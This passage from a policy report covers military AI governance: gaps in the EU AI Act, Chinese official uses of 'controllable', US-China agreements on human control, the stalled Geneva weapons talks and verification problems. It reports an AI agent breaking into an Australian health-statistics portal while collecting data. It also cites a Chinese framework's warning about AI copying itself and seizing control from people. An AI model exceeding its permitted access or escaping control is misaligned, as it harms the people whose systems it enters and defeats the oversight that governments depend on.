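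The protection has several gaps. The developer examines its model in general, without testing whether soldiers could notice and correct a bad supply plan. It reports its findings to the Commission, so a defence ministry would have to ask the developer for them. If the French company retrains the model on military data, the original results may no longer apply. Even for civilian products, the Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as a new developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A developer that made a model solely for an army would probably have no duties under the Act.

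### European defence guidance

The EU has tried to fill part of the gap with advice. The European Defence Agency, which helps member states work together on military technology, published a white paper, *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, in 2025. National defence ministries had approved it in December 2024, according to a Delft University of Technology listing, but it does not create legal duties.

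Its annexes are more practical than NATO's principles. One defines the qualities of a trustworthy system and suggests how to measure them, for example by introducing errors and simulating attacks. Another, on European Defence Agency use cases, deals with keeping AI up to date in a spread-out and contested setting. It calls for a clear view of the system's status that operators can interpret, so that they understand the decisions they are about to take. Operators would need this to notice a fault, which the crew at Dhahran could not do. The agency can recommend such a display, but national governments decide whether to buy systems without one.

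### Who signs, and on what evidence

None of these arrangements requires one named person to certify that a military AI system is controllable. They differ in how close they come:

| | Who takes responsibility | For what | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| British military system | An approver chosen by risk rating | The project's remaining risks, including those to human control | Tests, a risk assessment and an account of where people exercise control |
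| NATO's own system | The project's owner | Following the six principles | A periodic self-assessment, and later a certificate |
| Military system in an EU country | Whoever national rules name | Whatever national rules require | No common EU standard |
| Large commercial model sold in the EU | Its developer | Systemic risks, including loss of control | The developer's evaluations and incident reports |

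The British approver considers a particular system in the job it will do, which is what matters most to the people who depend on it. But the project team chooses the rating that determines who approves the system, and the approver may know little about misalignment. The developer of a large model knows much more about misalignment, and the European Commission can fine a developer that neglects its duties, but neither the developer nor the Commission has to consider how an army will use the model.

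A defence ministry could combine the two through its contracts. Before approving its supply agent, the British Army could require the developer to hand over the loss-of-control assessment it prepared for the Commission. Army testers could then focus on what the assessment doesn't cover, such as whether tired staff would notice a wrong order. The developer might want to remove trade secrets first, so the contract would have to specify which test results the developer must share.

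## China's policy and agreements between states on human control

China publishes detailed rules for AI services used by the public, but very little about how its armed forces test or approve AI. Its official texts call for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable". This wording resembles the White House's requirements in NSPM-11, but in Chinese usage "controllable" can mean that people can stop a system, that the Communist Party can govern its output, or that no foreign supplier can cut it off. China, the United States and other countries have made several agreements on human control of military AI, but none legally requires a government to test a system or show anyone the results.

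### "Controllable" in Chinese official texts

Chinese security policy used the word "controllable" before it addressed AI. The National Security Law of 2015 calls for "secure and controllable" core network technology, infrastructure and data, and foreign companies complained at the time that officials used such language to favour Chinese products. In July 2017 the government's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* called for AI development that was safe, reliable and controllable. Xi Jinping repeated these goals in October 2018 at a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership.

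A set of advisory ethical norms from September 2021, written by a government-appointed expert committee, comes closest to the American concept. The norms give people the right to stop using an AI service and to halt a system at any time. Like the Pentagon's governability principle, they cover shutting a system down, but they provide less guidance on detecting or repairing faults.

Xi held another Politburo session on AI in April 2025. The state news agency Xinhua reported in English that he called for self-reliance and practical application (*Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI*, 2025). Xinhua's full Chinese account (2025) uses "controllable" in two senses. Xi wanted monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. He also wanted chips and basic software that are *zizhu kekong*, roughly "independent and controllable", so that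 China does not rely on foreign suppliers.

A Chinese supply-planning agent on Chinese chips would be controllable in the second sense even if nobody noticed that it was sending every convoy too little fuel, while an American model with well-tested safeguards would not be, because Washington could cut off access. The White House also wants both secure supply and the ability to monitor and correct AI, since NSPM-11 forbids suppliers to disable military systems, but it uses "controllability" only for monitoring and correction. China has practical reasons to care about supply. The US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips again in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

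### Registration before public release

Political control is clearest in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023. They forbid AI services to produce, among other things, content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. Carvao (2026) explains in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* that a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This is formally a filing, but in practice it works much like a licence because the regulator can test the model and keep the company waiting.

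A technical standard from February 2024 sets out what the assessment should contain. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, such as content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and infringement of privacy. It must test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer.

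Neither the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 nor Britain's JSP 936 provides numerical pass marks like these. The marks are fairly loose, since a model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. The larger limitation is that the test examines only what a chatbot writes. An agent could pass it and still ignore an order to stop, because testers neither give it a task nor try to interrupt it.

Carvao likens this system to CAISI's testing of American models, because both governments want to look at a model before its public release. But American developers take part voluntarily, and CAISI mostly measures skills such as hacking, while Chinese registration is compulsory and largely concerns content.

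The *Interim Measures* do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A model the People's Liberation Army (PLA) builds for its own staff would therefore not need to be registered. The PLA could adapt a registered commercial model, but registration would be weak evidence that the model suited military work. A registered model might even be less suitable than an unregistered one if training to avoid sensitive subjects made it refuse an intelligence analyst's questions.

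### Loss of control in the AI Safety Governance Framework

The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, written by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, is the Chinese text that deals most directly with misalignment. Version 1.0 (2024) already listed the possibility of AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself and trying to seize control from people. It classed this as an ethical risk, much as the Pentagon's AI office put alignment under ethics in its own lexicon the same month.

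Version 2.0 of the framework, released on 15 September 2025, gives more weight to human control. It adds a principle that combines trustworthy use with preventing loss of control, and its guidelines for trustworthy AI include ultimate human control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called this a "major leap" (China Daily, 2025). According to Wang, the aim has changed from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control, and the framework protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

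*TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by the European standards project SESEC, points to detailed technical recommendations for each stage of a system's life, so the new principle has practical guidance behind it. But developers are not legally required to follow the framework. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) treats it as a roadmap for future standards and describes growing concern about both loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. If TC260 writes standards for agents as specific as its rules for chatbots, Chinese developers will have to show that people can stop their agents. Without such standards, the framework is mainly evidence of officials' concerns.

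Chinese law has since moved a little further. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 commits the state to strengthening AI risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision, but it sets no test for controllability.

### What is known about the PLA

China's public statements on military AI are mostly diplomatic. In a December 2021 position paper for the UN, China said that weapon systems must remain under human control and that states should try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. It has also told the UN that an autonomous weapon is unacceptable if it has all five of these features: it is lethal, acts without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and teaches itself to go beyond what people expect.

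This prohibition is very narrow because it covers only weapons with all five characteristics. It would not cover a munition that searches a valley and attacks any tank it recognises if an operator could recall the munition, or if the munition did not learn in use. The Pentagon's directive would require three senior officials to approve the recallable munition. China may have an equivalent procedure, but it has not published one.

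China has general rules for testing military equipment. In February 2022 the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, put new regulations into force. State media described trials that continue from development into service, under conditions close to combat. They published only a summary of the regulations, so outsiders cannot tell how the rules apply to a trained neural network that changes with every update.

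Chinese military writers have been fairly frank about their doubts about AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI in warfare. The Chinese writers expected AI to be central to future wars, but worried that systems were hard to explain and trust, and that the PLA lacked good data and was not ready to test AI properly. China last fought a major war in 1979, so it has little combat data of its own. Commentators in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, have argued that AI should support commanders, not replace them.

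These writers do not set policy, and some may exaggerate problems to win research money. Their articles show that people close to the PLA recognise the same problem as the Pentagon's testers, but not what the PLA does about it. A centralised army with a strong interest in obedience might well be slow to delegate decisions to software it cannot predict, but it might also prefer software to officers whose loyalty or skill it doubts. The public record does not settle which is more likely, and no rule published in 2026 appears to have changed that.

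### What governments have agreed

Six main international texts or proposals deal with human control of military AI. The US State Department launched its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and revised it that November. Presidents Biden and Xi issued a statement on nuclear weapons in November 2024. The third REAIM summit, on "responsible AI in the military domain", was held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. In November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi reached an understanding at Shenzhen, UN weapons talks in Geneva produced a decision, and Britain proposed a Manchester Compact.

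| | Main demand | Who joined | Binding? | How anyone could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration | Test military AI for defined uses, and be able to switch off a misbehaving system | 58 states by late 2024, but not China or Russia | No | Each state describes its own measures |
| Nuclear statement | People control the decision to use nuclear weapons | United States and China | No | No method given |
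| A Coruña summit text | Human responsibility, risk assessment, testing and training | 35 of 85 states attending, but not the United States or China | No | States share information if their security allows |
| Shenzhen understanding | A person takes part in major military decisions | United States and China | No treaty | No method announced |
| Geneva decision | Work out an "instrument" on autonomous weapons | All 128 parties to the convention | Status left open | Depends on the instrument |
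| Manchester Compact | Human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use | Nobody yet | Undecided | Independent checks, by bodies not yet chosen |

The Political Declaration is strongest on testing. It calls on states to test AI rigorously throughout its life and to check that systems that keep learning have not lost critical safety features. It also calls for senior officials to oversee the most consequential uses. Much of this repeats the Pentagon's 2020 principles, so the United States was largely asking others to adopt rules it already had. The first version also called on states to keep people in control of all actions critical to nuclear decisions, but the November revision left that out.

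The REAIM summits have lost support over time. About 60 states, including the United States and China, backed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, neither country endorsed the text. The increasingly specific texts may have deterred some governments, but American policy had also changed. Several of the countries with the most advanced military AI have therefore not made even a voluntary commitment to test it.

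### The nuclear statement and the Shenzhen understanding

At their meeting in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The statement was the first of its kind between the two countries. Neither had to give up much to make it, because neither government was openly proposing to let a computer launch a nuclear weapon.

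The two governments' commitment to human control covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president ordered retaliation, a person would have made the decision and both governments would have kept the commitment. The provision dropped from the Political Declaration was broader, because it covered actions critical to informing the decision as well as carrying it out.

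CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI "拐点"？* (2026), a programme from China's state broadcaster, recounts a CNN report from September about an American patrol at sea. An intelligence analyst's chatbot had misidentified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material, and the military began preparing to board. An officer then rechecked the intelligence report and found that AI had helped to write it. Chinese state television has an interest in publicising American mistakes, but this story originated with CNN. The operation nearly went ahead on false information even though a person was in charge throughout.

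Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had agreed people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. According to AsiaOne, he said in the same sentence that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and he later spoke of not launching a major operation without human involvement.

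These versions differ a great deal. If a person must take part in every decision, a munition may not choose its own target, but if a person need only take part in launching a *major operation*, a president could approve a campaign such as the one against Iran and leave software to choose all 13,000 targets. The narrower version would require no change to Directive 3000.09, which already permits weapons that select targets themselves. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the pledge would work, and there appears to be no published joint text to settle which version they meant.

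### How the Geneva talks lost the word "negotiate"

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose parties have banned some weapons, most recently blinding lasers in 1995. Government experts have discussed autonomous weapons there since 2014, and a conference in November 2026 had to decide what to do with their work. More than 100 states wanted new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year.

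The parties decide by consensus, which in practice lets any of them block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how this changed the text during the week:

| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
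| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify existing law |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | Negotiate "an instrument" that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| About 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

A clear majority had backed the first version. The parties adopted the last version shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November. It commits them to more talks, where any party can again block a binding result.

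Accounts differ on who was to blame. The Guardian emphasised Russia, which refused to accept the word "negotiate" and whose delegates reportedly lacked Moscow's permission to agree to any negotiations. Løvold, who supports new law, and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blame the United States as well. Russia's refusal was probably decisive on the last night, but by Løvold's account both countries had spent months weakening the text. The outcome is in tension with Bessent's interview the day before, when he presented human involvement in military decisions as a major achievement. Washington apparently finds the principle easier to accept as an understanding between two presidents than as a rule that a court or another government could cite.

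Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could now negotiate outside the convention. A group of states did this for landmines in 1997, agreeing a complete ban after talks under the same convention had produced only limits. A treaty made this way could be much stronger than anything Russia would accept. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban and would probably stay out of this treaty too. It would then restrain the countries that least needed restraining, unless it made the weapons so disreputable that others held back, as some did with landmines.

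### The alert channel between Washington and Beijing

The most practical agreement of 2026 concerns accidents. On 20 September Bessent proposed that the United States and China warn each other about serious AI incidents, and left chip controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Within a week Trump and Xi had agreed to set up a communication channel and a regular dialogue, with the next round due in November. The first round took place under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Using the trade consultations may have made the round easier to arrange, but it does not obviously bring in the officers who run military AI.

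The two governments issued separate announcements. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares them and finds that they match closely, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. According to the White House, as reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the leaders had agreed on the American term. The difference is trivial, but it shows how easily two governments can describe the same meeting differently when they have not signed anything.

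*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said in November he expected the United States and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in control. It also reports that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead.

It is unclear whether the channel works yet. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV News in the autumn that he understood it was already running. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported in mid-November that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

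The time it takes to notice an incident matters as well as the threshold. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting medical data broke into a portal run by Australia's health statistics agency, as CCTV News also recounts. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australians on 10 September. A hotline can carry a message in minutes, but it would not have helped before OpenAI discovered the break-in. It could have shortened the delay after that if the company had been obliged to tell its own government and officials had passed the warning on.

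*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that Washington and Beijing need to communicate regularly before an emergency. The precedent most people cite is the Moscow-Washington hotline, which opened in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled between the superpowers. The hotline let leaders explain their intentions, but a government sending an AI alert would have to explain an unintended event to a rival with good reason to suspect an excuse. If an American agent broke into a Chinese military network, Beijing would be more likely to believe it was an accident if it had already received and checked a few less alarming warnings.

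### Britain's proposed compact

On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed the Manchester Compact, which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Under the part on human oversight, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. This is closer to NSPM-11's definition of controllability than anything in the UN text. Disclosure and independent checks would go further than the Political Declaration, in which each state describes its own conduct.

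The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, which is an advantage over a treaty that they boycott. But it works by consensus, and its declarations are political promises. It is also unclear whether the compact would apply to armed forces. Governments could agree to independent checks on commercial models and exempt military ones, as the EU did in its AI Act. Those checks would still help defence ministries that buy commercial models, provided the checkers shared their findings.

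### Whether rivals share an interest in control

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, argues for cooperation by analogy with the Cold War. In remarks that CCTV News broadcast, he said that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to avoid nuclear war because neither wanted one, and that no country wants AI to take over. A narrower version of this argument applies to ordinary failures. Neither a Chinese nor an American commander wants a munition that attacks the wrong ship, and an accident by either side could start a war that both would rather avoid.

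Former American officials have made the more self-interested argument that talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials presumably hope to learn similar things about the United States.

A shared interest in avoiding accidents may not be enough, because testing takes time and a rival might use it to get ahead. At A Coruña the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described this as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. A simple model shows when that is true. Suppose a state gains 3 points by fielding AI before its rival and loses 3 if the rival gets there first. Skipping tests brings failures, which cost the state either 2 points or 4:

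| What the state does | Result if the rival tests | Result if the rival skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tests its systems | 0 | −3 |
| Skips tests, and failures cost 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Skips tests, and failures cost 4 | −1 | −4 |

If failures set a side back 2 points, skipping tests is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both sides then skip them and lose 2 points each, although both would have been better off testing. If failures set a side back 4 points, each side does best by testing, even if it is sure that the rival won't. An agreement therefore helps most when leaders think failures do less harm than falling behind, which is also when each side has the most reason to cheat and the most need to verify that the other is complying.

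The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, which accepts "imperfect alignment" in exchange for speed, seems to reflect a judgement that failures would do less harm. The Chinese writers who doubt that AI is ready seem to expect more harm, although they do not make the decision. Leaders do not know how harmful failures would be, so talks can help even without verification. A convincing account of an accident on one side may persuade the other that failures are more harmful than it had assumed, and it will then test more out of self-interest.

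Verification is very hard where the incentive to cheat is strong. Cold War inspectors could count missile silos from satellites, but a photograph cannot show whether a drone needs an operator's approval to attack, because the difference may be a software setting that a technician can change in minutes. Battlefield behaviour gives some evidence, since a drone that finds new targets while its radio is jammed is probably selecting them without an operator. But this evidence comes only once the weapon is in use, and the operator might have selected the target before launch.

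Governments could do somewhat better with cryptographic hashes, short codes that reveal whether anyone has altered a file. A state could register the hash of the software it had tested, and inspectors could compare it with the software on randomly chosen weapons. If one weapon in ten in a large stock secretly carried a different version, inspectors who checked 30 would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. However, the state would have to let a rival's inspectors near its weapons, and it could load new software after they left. A matching hash would show only that the weapon carried the registered version, so inspectors would still have to take the state's word for how that version performed in tests.

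Few armed forces would hand over those results, which could show a rival how to fool their systems. Even sharing test methods is risky, because a rival that tests better will have more effective weapons. In the early 1960s American officials spoke openly about the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. These locks make a weapon safer without making it more accurate. Methods for interrupting a runaway agent should be fairly safe to share for the same reason, but methods for measuring how well a network finds targets are much less safe to share.

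The two sides also have unequal access to each other's AI systems. CAISI could download the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and test it without asking anyone, but China cannot do the same with closed American models. Neither side can examine the other's military systems.

The promise to report accidents is the easiest one to check. If an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese system, China may find the traces and can see whether a warning came, and how late. A government that regularly stayed silent would sometimes be caught. But a rival can't check for accidents this way if they stay inside the other country's military networks, and these include most of the failures that it could use to judge whether the other side's systems are under control.
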